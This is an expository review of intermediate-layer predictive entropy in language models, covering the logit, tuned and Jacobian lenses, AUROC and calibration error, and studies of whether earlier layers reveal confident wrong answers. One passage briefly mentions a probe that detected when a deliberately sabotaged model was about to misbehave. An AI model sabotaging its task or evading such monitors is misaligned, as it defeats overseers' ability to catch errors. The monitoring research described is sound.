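# Intermediate-layer predictive entropy as a signal of reliability in language models

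## The question and the measures it needs

A language model writes text one small unit at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next unit. Predictive entropy measures how widely the probability is spread across these options. It is low when one option has nearly all the probability and high when many options share it. The model computes these probabilities through a series of processing stages called layers, and a little extra arithmetic after any layer gives a provisional set of probabilities. Intermediate-layer predictive entropy is the entropy of such a provisional set. Researchers study it because it may help distinguish a model's wrong answers from its right ones, including wrong answers given with great confidence.

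Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) give an example of such an answer in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, which gas concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off. The correct answer is hydrogen chloride, which the model had given in all six preliminary runs. When they added a harmless preamble in the voice of a child with a big school project, the model answered "hydrogen gas", with a probability of 0.98 on the answer's first token.

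Errors like this are fairly common. The team looked only at questions that a model had shown it could answer, and chose the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10 and 40 percent of the wrong answers were above this threshold. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) later found a similar range, 9 to 43 percent, in *HACK*.

Someone who sees only the 0.98 has no reason to doubt the answer. But ten layers earlier, the probability may still have been divided between several gases. If so, and if correct answers do not usually show such a split at the same depth, the error was detectable before the output. Both studies measured certainty at the output, so neither tested this.

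### From text to a probability distribution

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of many thousands. It turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and carries one such vector per token position through all its layers. This running vector is the residual stream. Each layer reads it and adds two updates to it:

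h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention update + feed-forward update

Here h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ. The attention update brings in information from earlier positions in the text, while the feed-forward update works on each position separately. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that the residual stream is the only channel through which the parts of a standard transformer (the architecture behind nearly all current language models) communicate across layers and positions.

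After the last layer the model normalizes the vector, which fixes its scale, and multiplies it by a large matrix, the unembedding. The product is one score per vocabulary token, its logit. The softmax function turns logits z into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), with the sum running over all tokens u

The result is the final distribution. The model picks a token from it, appends that token to the text, and repeats the computation for the next token.

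Each layer adds to the vector without changing its number of components, so one can also apply the normalization and the unembedding at an intermediate layer, a method called the logit lens. Whether the resulting numbers should count as the model's "prediction so far" is a separate, difficult question.

### Predictive entropy

For a distribution p over tokens, the Shannon entropy is

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

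Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. With a vocabulary of four tokens, a peaked distribution of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 has an entropy of 0.17 nats. An even distribution, with 0.25 on each token, has 1.39 nats, the maximum for four tokens. The maximum is the logarithm of the vocabulary size, so for 100,000 tokens it is about 11.5 nats. Computing H at every layer for one token position gives a sequence of values called the entropy profile.

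A simpler score is the probability of the top token, which was 0.98 in the hydrogen example. Entropy usually falls as this probability rises, but it also depends on how the remaining probability is spread. Suppose the top token has probability 0.5. If one other token has the remaining 0.5, the two are equally likely and the entropy is 0.69 nats. If fifty other tokens have 0.01 each, there is no clear alternative to the top token and the entropy is 2.65 nats.

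Neither number is the probability that the answer is right. Liang and colleagues use "uncertainty" for the spread of the model's predictions, which has no ground truth, and "confidence" for the belief that an answer is correct, which one can check. Predictions can also be spread across different ways of writing the same answer. "10 cents" and "$0.10" begin with different tokens, so a model that is sure of the amount but not of the notation has high entropy at the first token.

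The literature uses very similar names for another kind of entropy curve, which tracks how uncertain a model's answer is from one written reasoning step to the next. Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, sampled five completions after each step and computed the entropy of their final answers. On 300 grade-school arithmetic problems, chains whose entropy never rose by more than a tiny tolerance reached the correct answer 68.8 percent of the time, compared with 46.8 percent for the rest. Each point on that curve requires several new generations, whereas a single pass through the model yields a full entropy profile across the layers at one position. Because one curve follows the text and the other follows the layers, a finding about one is at most suggestive about the other.

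### Why low entropy need not mean a correct answer

Entropy is computed only from the model's probabilities, while judging correctness requires facts about the world, or in practice an answer key. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues, 2026) bases its analysis on this difference and gives a counterexample small enough to work through by hand.

A question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and the model starts with probability 0.5 on each, which gives an entropy of 0.69 nats. It then writes one of two equally likely reasoning steps. The first raises the probability of the correct answer to 0.9, and the second lowers it to 0.1. Either way, the entropy drops to 0.33 nats, so the model becomes more certain. Yet the logarithm of the correct answer's probability rises by 0.59 after the first step and falls by 1.61 after the second, so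 on average it falls by 0.51.

The sign is negative partly because the logarithm falls more in the bad case than it rises in the good one. In plain probabilities, the average stays at exactly 0.5. Even this result is damaging, because the entropy halved on every run and the model's most probable answer is still right half the time.

The gap would close if the steps that reduce entropy also raised the log-probability of the correct answer on average. The definition of entropy doesn't guarantee this, but the paper argues that training on correct worked solutions tends to produce it. As an indirect test, the team correlated answer entropy with the improbability of the correct answer along chains of reasoning in sixteen models. A positive correlation means that the correct answer tends to become more probable as entropy falls. On the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K, the correlation was −0.32 for the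 pretrained version of Llama-3.1-8B and 0.76 for the instruction-tuned version. However, two pretrained Qwen models already had correlations of 0.68 and 0.78. The correlation also depends on difficulty. For a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, it fell from 0.80 on GSM8K to −0.77 on harder competition mathematics, where the correct answer tended to become less probable as the model grew more certain.

These correlations concern written steps, so their figures cannot be applied to layers. The counterexample still applies, because the arithmetic is the same if each "step" is a block of layers and the good and bad cases each occur on half of the questions. A fall in entropy from layer 15 to layer 25 shows that the model is settling on an answer, but outside evidence is needed to show that such answers tend to be correct.

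*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) notes that models trained to decline unanswerable questions produce "I don't know" at low entropy, so entropy alone can't distinguish an honest refusal from a confidently stated fact. Answer keys also contain errors, so every accuracy figure in this field counts some acceptable answers as wrong. For example, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* lists "species richness" as a confident mistake when a model gives it as the name for the number of different species in an area. The key has "biodiversity", but most ecologists would probably accept the model's answer.

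### Ranking and calibration

To test whether a score such as entropy is useful, researchers collect answers, mark each one right or wrong, and compare the marks with the scores. They mainly use two measures, each for a different question.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one. The AUROC is how often the bet wins. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. When entropy is the measure, lower entropy counts as higher confidence.

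A confidence score is calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that, for example, 70 percent of the answers given a score of 70 percent are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a score is from being calibrated. To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers.

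Here are five invented answers with three different scores, using ten bins of equal width:

| Answer | Outcome | Raw score | Raw score minus 0.35 | Constant score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| B | correct | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| C | wrong | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| D | correct | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| E | wrong | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
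| **ECE** | | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Three correct and two wrong answers make six pairs. The raw score ranks five of them correctly and misorders D and C, so its AUROC is 0.83. But its confidence is about 95 percent on a set where 60 percent of the answers are correct, so its ECE is 0.35. Subtracting the same amount from every score removes most of that error without changing the ranking, so AUROC stays the same. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) stresses this property of AUROC. The constant score is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

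The same thing happens with real data. Zhao used four formulas to convert the average log-probability of the tokens in the first reasoning step into a confidence. All four ranked the 300 problems identically, but their ECE ranged from 0.133 to 0.265.

An entropy of 1.4 nats is not a probability, so ECE applies only after entropy has been converted to a probability using a function fitted on labelled examples (a calibration set). AUROC can be computed from entropy directly, which is one reason most work on intermediate entropy reports it. ECE also has the weakness that its value depends on how the bins are chosen.

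AUROC figures are easy to overrate, though. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts typical values for factual questions, across many methods, at 0.70 to 0.85. It then simulates a system with an AUROC of 0.71 that is wrong 25 percent of the time. To reduce errors to 5 percent by withholding doubtful answers, the system must also withhold 52 percent of its correct ones. With an AUROC of 0.85, it must still withhold about 28 percent of them. And because AUROC averages over all pairs of correct and incorrect answers, a score can have a high AUROC by detecting the many hesitant errors while missing the confident ones, which are the errors that make earlier layers interesting.

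### Three claims to keep apart

The weakest claim is that intermediate entropy predicts correctness. Supporting it requires an AUROC reliably above 0.5 on questions with known answers. Much existing work tests this claim. *LLM Microscope* (2025) feeds layer-by-layer entropies, among other quantities, to a classifier that predicts whether an answer is right. *TriLens* (2026) uses three entropies per layer and beats an earlier detector, ICR Probe, in all twelve combinations of model and benchmark tested, by an average of 12.1 AUROC points. But a signal can predict correctness only because it resembles the final distribution, which anyone with access to the output probabilities can already read.

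A second claim, that intermediate entropy adds information beyond the final distribution, needs its own test. This test should compare a predictor that uses only the final distribution with one that also uses intermediate entropy, on the same questions. Liang and colleagues ran a related comparison with hidden vectors in place of entropies. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, hidden vectors raised the AUROC from 0.884 to 0.908 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 0.894 to 0.899 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The gains were largest on confident errors, which is encouraging, but they were small. Entropy reduces each vector to a single number and may well keep less of the useful information.

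The third claim is that the signal still works under distribution shift, when the inputs differ from those used to set it up. This can fail in two ways. First, the signal may still rank answers correctly but need a different threshold. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* states that output-entropy thresholds tuned on a balanced set of 200 questions will not transfer directly to settings with a different proportion of answerable questions. New labelled examples can fix this. Second, the relation between entropy and reliability may reverse, as the same paper reports for requests for citations. Every threshold then flags the more reliable answers, and the score is not useful until the user discovers the reversal.

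## Reading a next-token distribution from an intermediate layer

All three claims concern distributions that a model never outputs, so researchers have to construct them using a method called a lens. Different lenses can give different entropies for the same vector.

### The logit lens

The simplest lens treats an intermediate vector as if it were the final layer's output. It comes from *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 blog post by nostalgebraist about OpenAI's GPT-2. A toy model with four-component vectors and a three-token vocabulary (A, B and C) shows the arithmetic. Suppose the residual stream at some position is (3, 3, 3, 3) after layer 15.

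1. Apply the final normalization. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 divide the vector by its root mean square, which is 3 here, so the result is (1, 1, 1, 1). Real models also multiply each component by a learned weight, which the toy model leaves out.
2. Multiply by the unembedding, which has one row per token. With rows (2, 0, 0, 0) for A, (1, 0, 0, 0) for B and (0, 0, 0, 0) for C, the logits are 2, 1 and 0.
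3. Apply softmax. The probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and their entropy is 0.83 nats.

To see what this leaves out, write Δ(k) for everything that layer k adds to the stream, L for the last layer and W for the unembedding. The vector after the last layer is the vector at layer ℓ plus all the later additions, so

final logits = W · norm( h(ℓ) + Δ(ℓ+1) + … + Δ(L) )

logit lens = W · norm( h(ℓ) )

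Setting every later Δ to zero in the first line gives the second. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) derive the logit lens this way in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* and note that zero is a somewhat arbitrary choice. If the later layers add much the same vector on every input, the unembedding was trained with that vector present, and the logit lens removes it.

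As nostalgebraist noted, a model could rotate its vector at every layer and still compute the same outputs, and the lens would then return nonsense. The post gives two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. Each layer adds to the existing vector, so it is easiest to keep the same coordinates. Training also penalizes large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. In the 48-layer version of GPT-2, readouts from the early layers were often nonsense or shallow guesses. Later readouts converged fairly smoothly on the final distribution, in many cases long before the last layer.

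### Bias and drift

However, Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for GPT-Neo, BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, all open models from 2021 and 2022. In BLOOM and OPT, the top token in more than half of the layers was often the input token, which the model had just read. Low entropy in such a layer would reflect certainty about the input token rather than the next one.

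The lens can also be biased when its output looks sensible. To measure this, the team averaged the lens's probabilities over a large body of text, did the same for the final distribution, and compared the two averages using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) log( p(v) / q(v) )

This divergence is zero when q equals p and grows as q gives too little probability to tokens that are likely under p. For the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, it was 4 to 5 bits in most layers. At 4 bits, the lens gives tokens about one-sixteenth of the probability that the final layer gives them, on a geometric average weighted by the final layer's probabilities. The final distributions of a small and a large model from the Pythia research family differed by only 0.0068 bits.

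Bias of this size weakens the natural interpretation of a lens trajectory as a belief that the model updates with evidence. A rational belief shouldn't move in a predictable direction. If a lens always assigns certain tokens too little probability at layer 10, their probability will predictably rise in later layers, and that rise provides no information about the particular question.

Belrose and colleagues attributed part of the problem to drift in the model's representations across layers. They computed the covariance of the hidden vectors at each layer, which measures how much each component varies and which components vary together. They found that it changes steadily with depth and often sharply at the last layer. A few components with very large variance, called rogue dimensions, make this worse. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, two of them appear at layer 4 and dominate the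 covariance from there on.

### The tuned lens

Their remedy is to translate each vector into the final layer's format before decoding it:

tuned lens = W · norm( A(ℓ) · h(ℓ) + b(ℓ) )

Each layer has its own matrix A(ℓ), which corrects for drift, and constant vector b(ℓ), which represents the average contribution of the later layers. Training adjusts only A and b, with the model and its unembedding frozen, to minimize the average of KL(final distribution ‖ tuned lens distribution). Because the target is the model's own output rather than a set of correct answers, training does not push the lens to learn facts that the model lacks. Training took 250 steps of about 260,000 tokens each, and a full set of lenses took less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

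The tuned lens had much lower bias and came closer to the final distribution in every model family they tried. *Darkness Visible* (2026) has a layer-by-layer comparison for a twelve-layer model, over 204,800 tokens of text. It gives the share of positions at which each lens's top token was the actual next token:

| Layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding (before any layer) | 0.7% | 3.5% |
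| 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| 9 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| 11 (last) | 39.0% | 39.0% |

The logit lens and the tuned lens necessarily agree at the final layer and differ most in the middle layers. The choice of lens can change the sign of a result. Belrose and colleagues measured how many layers it took for Pythia's top answer to stop changing, and correlated this with how late in training the model had settled on that answer. For recognizing duplicate questions, the correlation was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens. The tuned lens gave the higher correlation on eight of eleven tasks.

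### When a change of scale looks like a change of certainty

Components that the unembedding doesn't use can distort the entropy without changing the token ranking. If the layers after 15 in the toy model only cancel the last three components, (3, 3, 3, 3) becomes (3, 0, 0, 0). The unembedding uses only the first component, which is still 3, but the root mean square has fallen from 3 to 1.5. The normalized vector is therefore now (2, 0, 0, 0), and the logits are 4, 2 and 0.

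| | Layer 15 | After the cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | (3, 3, 3, 3) | (3, 0, 0, 0) |
| Logits | 2, 1, 0 | 4, 2, 0 |
| Probabilities | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 |
| Entropy | 0.83 nats | 0.44 nats |

The ranking is the same and no layer has added any evidence for A over B, yet the entropy has almost halved. On an entropy profile, this drop would look like the model converging on a prediction.

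The model has become more certain in one sense, since sampling from the second distribution would produce A more often. But the layers in between did not necessarily compare the candidates. They may only have removed components unrelated to the next token, and rogue dimensions are an obvious source of such components.

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, separate the two effects algebraically. Any change to the stream has a direct part, which moves the logits, and an indirect part, which comes from the new normalization factor and rescales everything else. The indirect part can be nonzero even when the change is orthogonal to every direction that distinguishes the tokens. It was small at the last layer when the team deleted sentences from prompts. This result is mildly reassuring, but it comes from comparing two prompts at one layer. The indirect part could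 well be larger between layers, where the rogue dimensions appear and disappear.

Leaving out the normalization makes entropy depend directly on the vector's length, because doubling the vector then doubles every logit instead of leaving them unchanged. Published formulas differ on whether they include this step. *TriLens* applies the model's final normalization explicitly, while the formulas in the survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and in Ali, Caso and colleagues (2025), *Entropy-Lens*, have only the unembedding. Code often includes steps that a formula omits, so anyone comparing entropies from two papers needs to check whether each one applied the normalization.

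Counting candidate tokens doesn't avoid the problem, because rescaling the logits changes the count too. In the toy model, covering 80 percent of the probability takes two tokens before the cancellation and one after it. Ali and colleagues counted the tokens needed to cover 60 percent of the probability, and found that changes in this count from layer to layer correlate with changes in entropy, at 0.74 to 0.88 in four models. This supports reading entropy as a rough count of candidate tokens.

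A tuned lens can remove some of this distortion. In the toy case, it could learn to delete the last three components before normalizing, which would give logits of 4, 2 and 0 at both points. Because it has only one matrix per layer, it corrects distortion typical of that layer but not distortion specific to a single input. Comparing different questions at the same layer is safer than comparing layers, since much of the distortion is common to all the questions. A token's rank is safer still, because rescaling never reorders the logits.

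### Does a trained lens hide the disagreement?

The tuned lens has its own drawback for detecting errors. It is trained to match the final distribution, whereas researchers use intermediate entropy in the hope that earlier layers differ from that distribution in ways that help identify errors.

A tuned lens is trained to minimize the average KL divergence, so its best output for a given vector is the average of all the final distributions that follow that vector. In the hydrochloric acid question, suppose that some kind of vector at layer 22 leads to a confident "hydrogen chloride" half the time and a confident "hydrogen gas" the other half, depending on what information attention adds in later layers. An ideal tuned lens would give each answer a probability of about one half. Its entropy would correctly be high, because the output is still undecided.

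If the later layers turn every such vector into "hydrogen gas", the ideal lens would already give "hydrogen gas" at layer 22, with low entropy, no matter how much probability the logit lens gives the correct answer there. A perfectly trained lens therefore reveals the model's unpredictable errors but not its systematic ones.

Real tuned lenses are far from this ideal. They can only apply an affine map, and they learn from ordinary text, where such reversals may be rare. *Darkness Visible* reports that the tuned lens ranked the correct next token first in at least one layer for 47 percent of positions, but in the last layer for only 39 percent. So for about 8 percent of positions, the lens found the right token at an earlier layer but the model's output was wrong. Some of these must be luck, since a lens that guesses common words at thirteen depths will sometimes be right by chance. Still,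 a good deal of disagreement between the lens and the model's output remains after training.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, gives the most direct comparison of the lenses, and it supports the worry. The study used prompts that require an unspoken intermediate step. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to get to "Mars" in order to answer "red". With layers numbered by depth from 0 to 100, the tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 onward. The logit lens showed only meaningless fragments below layer 58, but showed "Mars" and then "red" in the upper layers. Over six sets of such prompts, the tuned lens recovered the hidden steps less often than the logit lens. Intermediate steps differ from rival answers that the model later drops, but neither is the final output, which is all the tuned lens is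 trained to match.

In the first third of the model, the learned matrix did almost nothing, and the tuned lens's advantage came from the constant b(ℓ) alone. Its prediction was therefore nearly independent of the input. This makes its entropy nearly the same for every question, so it can't separate right answers from wrong ones. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) likewise found that the tuned lens ranks very common tokens highest in early layers, but attributed this to the information those layers contain. The two explanations are largely compatible, because common tokens are the best prediction any lens can make from a vector that holds little information about the next token.

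Gurnee and colleagues prefer a third method, the Jacobian lens. It replaces A(ℓ) with a matrix that is measured rather than trained, which gives the average effect of a small change at layer ℓ on the final vector at the same position and all later ones. Of the three methods, it was the best at recovering the hidden steps but the worst at predicting the next token. Its entropy therefore describes what the model is disposed to output at some point and cannot replace next-token entropy. Replications have been mixed. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* reports that the core claims held on Qwen 3.6 27B. On GPT-2, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* found that even the best configuration of the Jacobian lens ranked the target words roughly 100 times lower than the logit lens did.

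The choice of lens seems to matter less for predicting whether an answer is correct than this suggests. *LLM Microscope* trained the same kind of classifier on features from each lens: entropy, the rank and probability of the chosen token, and whether that token was among the most likely. On TriviaQA, the logit lens gave accuracies of 78.2, 77.9 and 77.6 percent for three Llama models, and the tuned lens gave 77.9, 77.5 and 77.5. Always guessing the more common outcome would have given 69.9, 59.1 and 62.1. Because the classifiers used all the features together, these figures don't show how well either lens's entropy predicts correctness by itself.

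Tuned-lens trajectories also differ between right and wrong answers, but only weakly. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) measured the correlation between incorrectness and how late the model commits to its answer. The correlation was positive in 97 percent of cases but below 0.3 in 80 percent. It is unclear whether the lens or the models are responsible for this weakness. A study that applied both the tuned lens and the logit lens to the same questions would help to settle this.

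### Reading a single update

One can also pass a layer's attention update or its feed-forward update through the logit lens by itself:

attention readout = softmax( W · norm(attention update) )

The feed-forward readout has the same form as the attention readout. *TriLens* measures the entropy of both, along with that of the full residual stream. This is reasonable because the two updates may point in opposite directions, and the stream shows only their sum. It is also mathematically valid, since the updates are vectors in the same space as the stream. However, *TriLens* warns that the distributions from the updates are the readout preferences of an isolated update, not next-token predictions.

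The first of two reasons is that the model never decodes an update alone. An update's effect depends on what is already in the stream, and the update's own entropy can badly misrepresent that effect. Suppose the stream gives tokens A, B and C logits of 4, 2 and 0, and an update adds −3, 0 and 0 (ignoring normalization). Decoded alone, the update gives A a probability of 0.02 and splits the rest evenly between B and C. Its entropy is 0.79 nats, out of a maximum of 1.10, which looks like indecision. But adding it to the stream changes the logits to 1, 2 and 0, which switches the model's top token from A to B.

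The second reason is the normalization, which rescales every update to the same size. An update that barely changes the residual stream can therefore give as sharp a distribution as one that determines the answer.

Two other measures avoid these problems. Direct logit attribution, which Chlenski and colleagues present alongside the logit lens, projects each update onto the difference between two tokens' unembedding rows. This gives the amount by which the update favours one token over the other, preserving its sign and size. Once each amount is divided by the final normalization factor, the amounts add up to the final gap between the two logits. *LLM Microscope* instead decodes the full stream before and after the feed-forward update and measures how far the distribution has moved. Neither measure is an entropy, and neither measures how spread out the model's predictions are. Update entropies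 may still be useful to a classifier, which needs only a consistent difference between right and wrong answers.

### Decodable is not the same as used

A lens shows that a certain calculation can recover a token from a vector, but not that later layers use the same information. Barez and colleagues give the example of leftovers from earlier processing, which remain in the stream although no later layer reads them. A model can also have information that the lens misses. When nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", the model correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word reached the top of the readout only in the very last layers. The model had evidently stored the word somewhere, quite possibly at the position where it first occurred, and a lens reads only one position at a time.

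Finding out what a model uses takes an intervention. One method, amnesic probing, removes a single direction w from the vector and lets the model carry on:

h′ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

A change in the output after the removal suggests that the model was using something along w, but the removal can also damage neighbouring information. An unchanged output is ambiguous, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

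Belrose and colleagues tested their own lens this way. They searched for the directions that most affected the tuned lens at layer 18 of a small Pythia model, erased them one at a time, and compared the effects on the lens and on the model's output. The rank correlation was 0.89, so directions with larger effects on the lens also tended to have larger effects on the output. But Gurnee and colleagues found that, on their multi-step prompts, erasing the Jacobian lens's direction for a hidden step changed the output about twice as much as erasing the tuned or logit lens's direction for it.

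A warning signal only requires information that can be decoded from the model, while an explanation also requires evidence that the model uses that information. Barez and colleagues describe a simple probe that detected when a deliberately sabotaged model was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 0.99, and nobody had to show that the model used the direction the probe read. But if a lens shows "hydrogen chloride" at layer 22 and the model answers "hydrogen gas", it is still only a hypothesis that the model had the right answer and dropped it. Testing that hypothesis would mean strengthening or removing the "hydrogen chloride" direction at layer 22 and seeing whether the answer changes.

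## How predictive uncertainty changes from layer to layer

Even if every layer improves the prediction a little, entropy need not fall steadily from the first layer to the last. There is good evidence for the improvement. Belrose and colleagues found that each layer's update pointed in a direction that lowers the loss (the negative log-probability of the actual next token) at least 95 percent of the time. To see how entropy can rise while the loss falls, suppose one layer gives a wrong token a probability of 0.97 and three others, including the right one, 0.01 each. If the next layer gives all four 0.25, the loss falls from 4.6 to 1.4 nats while the entropy rises from 0.17 to 1.39.

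In real models, entropy can rise from one layer to the next. Ali and colleagues used the logit lens to compute entropy profiles for twelve models from the GPT, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 100 million to 9 billion parameters. Each model generated text from a blank prompt, and the team averaged the profiles over 32 tokens. In GPT models, entropy started high and gradually fell. In Llama models, it started low, climbed to a long plateau and fell only near the end. The two families share little besides the late fall, so no single profile is typical. The low start in Llama may be partly due to the logit lens, which can produce low-entropy but wrong predictions in early layers.

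Within a family, small and large models have nearly the same profile when depth is measured as a fraction of total layers. Profiles differ enough between families that a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each profile by the most similar ones it has seen, identified the family almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.98.

Profiles also depend on the task. The team gave six models 2,400 prompts to continue a short story, count its words or name its main idea. The same kind of classifier told the three tasks apart with an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.98. If a test set for error detection mixes easy and hard tasks, entropy at some layer may therefore appear to predict errors when it only identifies the task.

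### Expansion and pruning

Ali and colleagues interpret the change in entropy from one layer to the next,

ΔH(ℓ) = H(ℓ) − H(ℓ−1)

as a change in the number of candidate tokens. A rise is "expansion", in which more tokens come into consideration, and a fall is "pruning". This interpretation needs the candidate count to move with entropy, which it does, as the correlations in the previous section showed. It also needs neighbouring layers to have many candidates in common. Otherwise a fall could mean that a small new set had replaced a large old one. The overlap was consistently high in the models they checked. Still, a fall may reflect only a change of scale, not candidates that the model has weighed and rejected.

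To find out which kind of layer matters more, the team removed the contributions of some layers while models answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. For each question, they ranked the layers by ΔH and removed the 10 to 50 percent with the largest rises. They repeated the test by removing the layers with the largest falls, and again with randomly chosen layers.

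In both Llama 3.2 models, skipping only the layer with the largest rise reduced accuracy to chance (25 percent with four options). In three of the four Gemma 2 models, skipping the layers with rises did more damage than skipping the layers with falls. The instruction-tuned Gemma model with 2 billion parameters showed the opposite pattern.

Depth may explain part of the Llama result. Entropy in Llama starts low and then climbs, so the largest rise probably comes early, and early layers may be indispensable for reasons unrelated to entropy. Random skipping does not control for depth, so a better control would skip random layers at a similar depth.

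The test also concerns which layers a model needs, not whether their entropy reveals errors. Ali and colleagues studied errors separately, using the nearest-neighbour classifier to distinguish right from wrong MMLU answers. Its AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.74 for one Llama and one Gemma model, across three styles of prompt. The profile includes the last layer, and they did not report how well that layer did alone, so the result supports only the weakest of the three claims. They did compare the two for recognizing tasks, where the last layer of a Gemma model gave 0.77 and the full profile 0.90.

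### How quickly right and wrong answers converge

Errors might show up in the timing of a profile as well as its height. Brothers, Tien and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference*, compared correct and incorrect outputs of GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, on 330 English idioms. The model saw an idiom without its last word and had to supply that word. At each layer, the team decoded a distribution q with the logit lens and computed

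−log q(output token)

where the output token is the one the model finally chose. This number approaches zero as a layer comes to agree confidently with the output. Unlike entropy, it requires the output to be known, so it cannot give a warning before the last layer.

The correct and incorrect outputs separated visibly, and the incorrect ones converged less fully. At the last layer, the measure is the negative log-probability of the top token. It averaged 0.43 for correct outputs and 1.91 for incorrect ones, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 0.65 and 0.15. The last-layer AUROC was 0.92, which shows that the final distribution predicts correctness on this task, but not that earlier layers add anything.

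The individual idioms show how loose the link between speed and correctness can be:

| Prompt | Correct word | Layer from which it stays on top | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| great minds think | alike | 23 | 0.998 |
| pie in the | sky | 38 | 0.995 |
| never | mind | 48 (last) | 0.03 |

All three outputs were correct. For "Pie in the", the prediction went through "midst", "pudding", "mouth" and "pie" before reaching "sky", yet the model ended nearly certain. "Never" has so many natural continuations that a low probability is appropriate, and the model's output was arguably correct by chance. Brothers and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate uncertainty in the prompt from uncertainty in the model, and that it would miss a confident error.

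A longer context can slow convergence too. In *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, Kongmanee (2025) gave a model several documents, one of which contained the answer to a question, and counted the layers between the one where the correct token first ranked top in the logit lens and the one from which it stayed top. On average, this gap was longest when the relevant document was in the middle of the context. Accuracy was also lowest there, which fits the idea that slow convergence accompanies errors. But the gap describes only answers that ended up correct, so an answer may settle late just because its evidence was hard to find. Many other factors also influence timing, so the weak correlations between late commitment and error in the broader tuned-lens study described earlier are not surprising.

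### Confidence after the answer has settled

The top answer's probability can change a lot even after the answer itself has stopped changing. Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, studied this in four open models from 2023 and 2024 (Phi-2, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B). They used about 14,000 MMLU questions, divided into STEM, humanities, social science and other subjects. The prompt listed four options in random order and ended with "Answer:", so that the next token should be a letter from A to D.

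After each layer, they applied the logit lens and treated the probabilities of the four letters as the model's distribution over answers. The most probable letter was that layer's answer, and its probability was the layer's confidence. They then computed accuracy, ECE and maximum calibration error (MCE), the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin.

For Phi-2 on the humanities questions, accuracy stays close to chance until about layer 22 and levels off near layer 26. ECE then rises until about layer 28 and falls to 0.0345 at the last layer, number 31. Another plot of the same model and subjects ends at 0.0846, so the endpoint is uncertain, but the two curves have the same shape. Joshi and colleagues call the late fall a confidence correction phase. Their results for the STEM questions show it most clearly:

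| Layer | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.214 | 0.917 | 0.703 |
| 22 | 0.215 | 0.963 | 0.748 |
| 24 | 0.398 | 0.744 | 0.346 |
| 26 | 0.436 | 0.725 | 0.289 |
| 28 | 0.442 | 0.772 | 0.330 |
| 30 | 0.452 | 0.676 | 0.224 |
| 31 (last) | 0.446 | 0.504 | 0.059 |

Accuracy barely changes from layer 26 onward. Confidence rises slightly to 0.772 at layer 28, then drops to 0.504, close to the accuracy. The last layer accounts for about three-fifths of the fall in ECE after layer 28.

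The other models showed a similar pattern on MMLU. In Llama-3-8B, accuracy levelled off at about layer 17, long before ECE rose between layers 25 and 28. By the last layer, ECE had fallen to between 0.016 and 0.028 in all four subject groups. The delay between accuracy levelling off and ECE rising is good evidence that confidence can change separately from the choice of answer.

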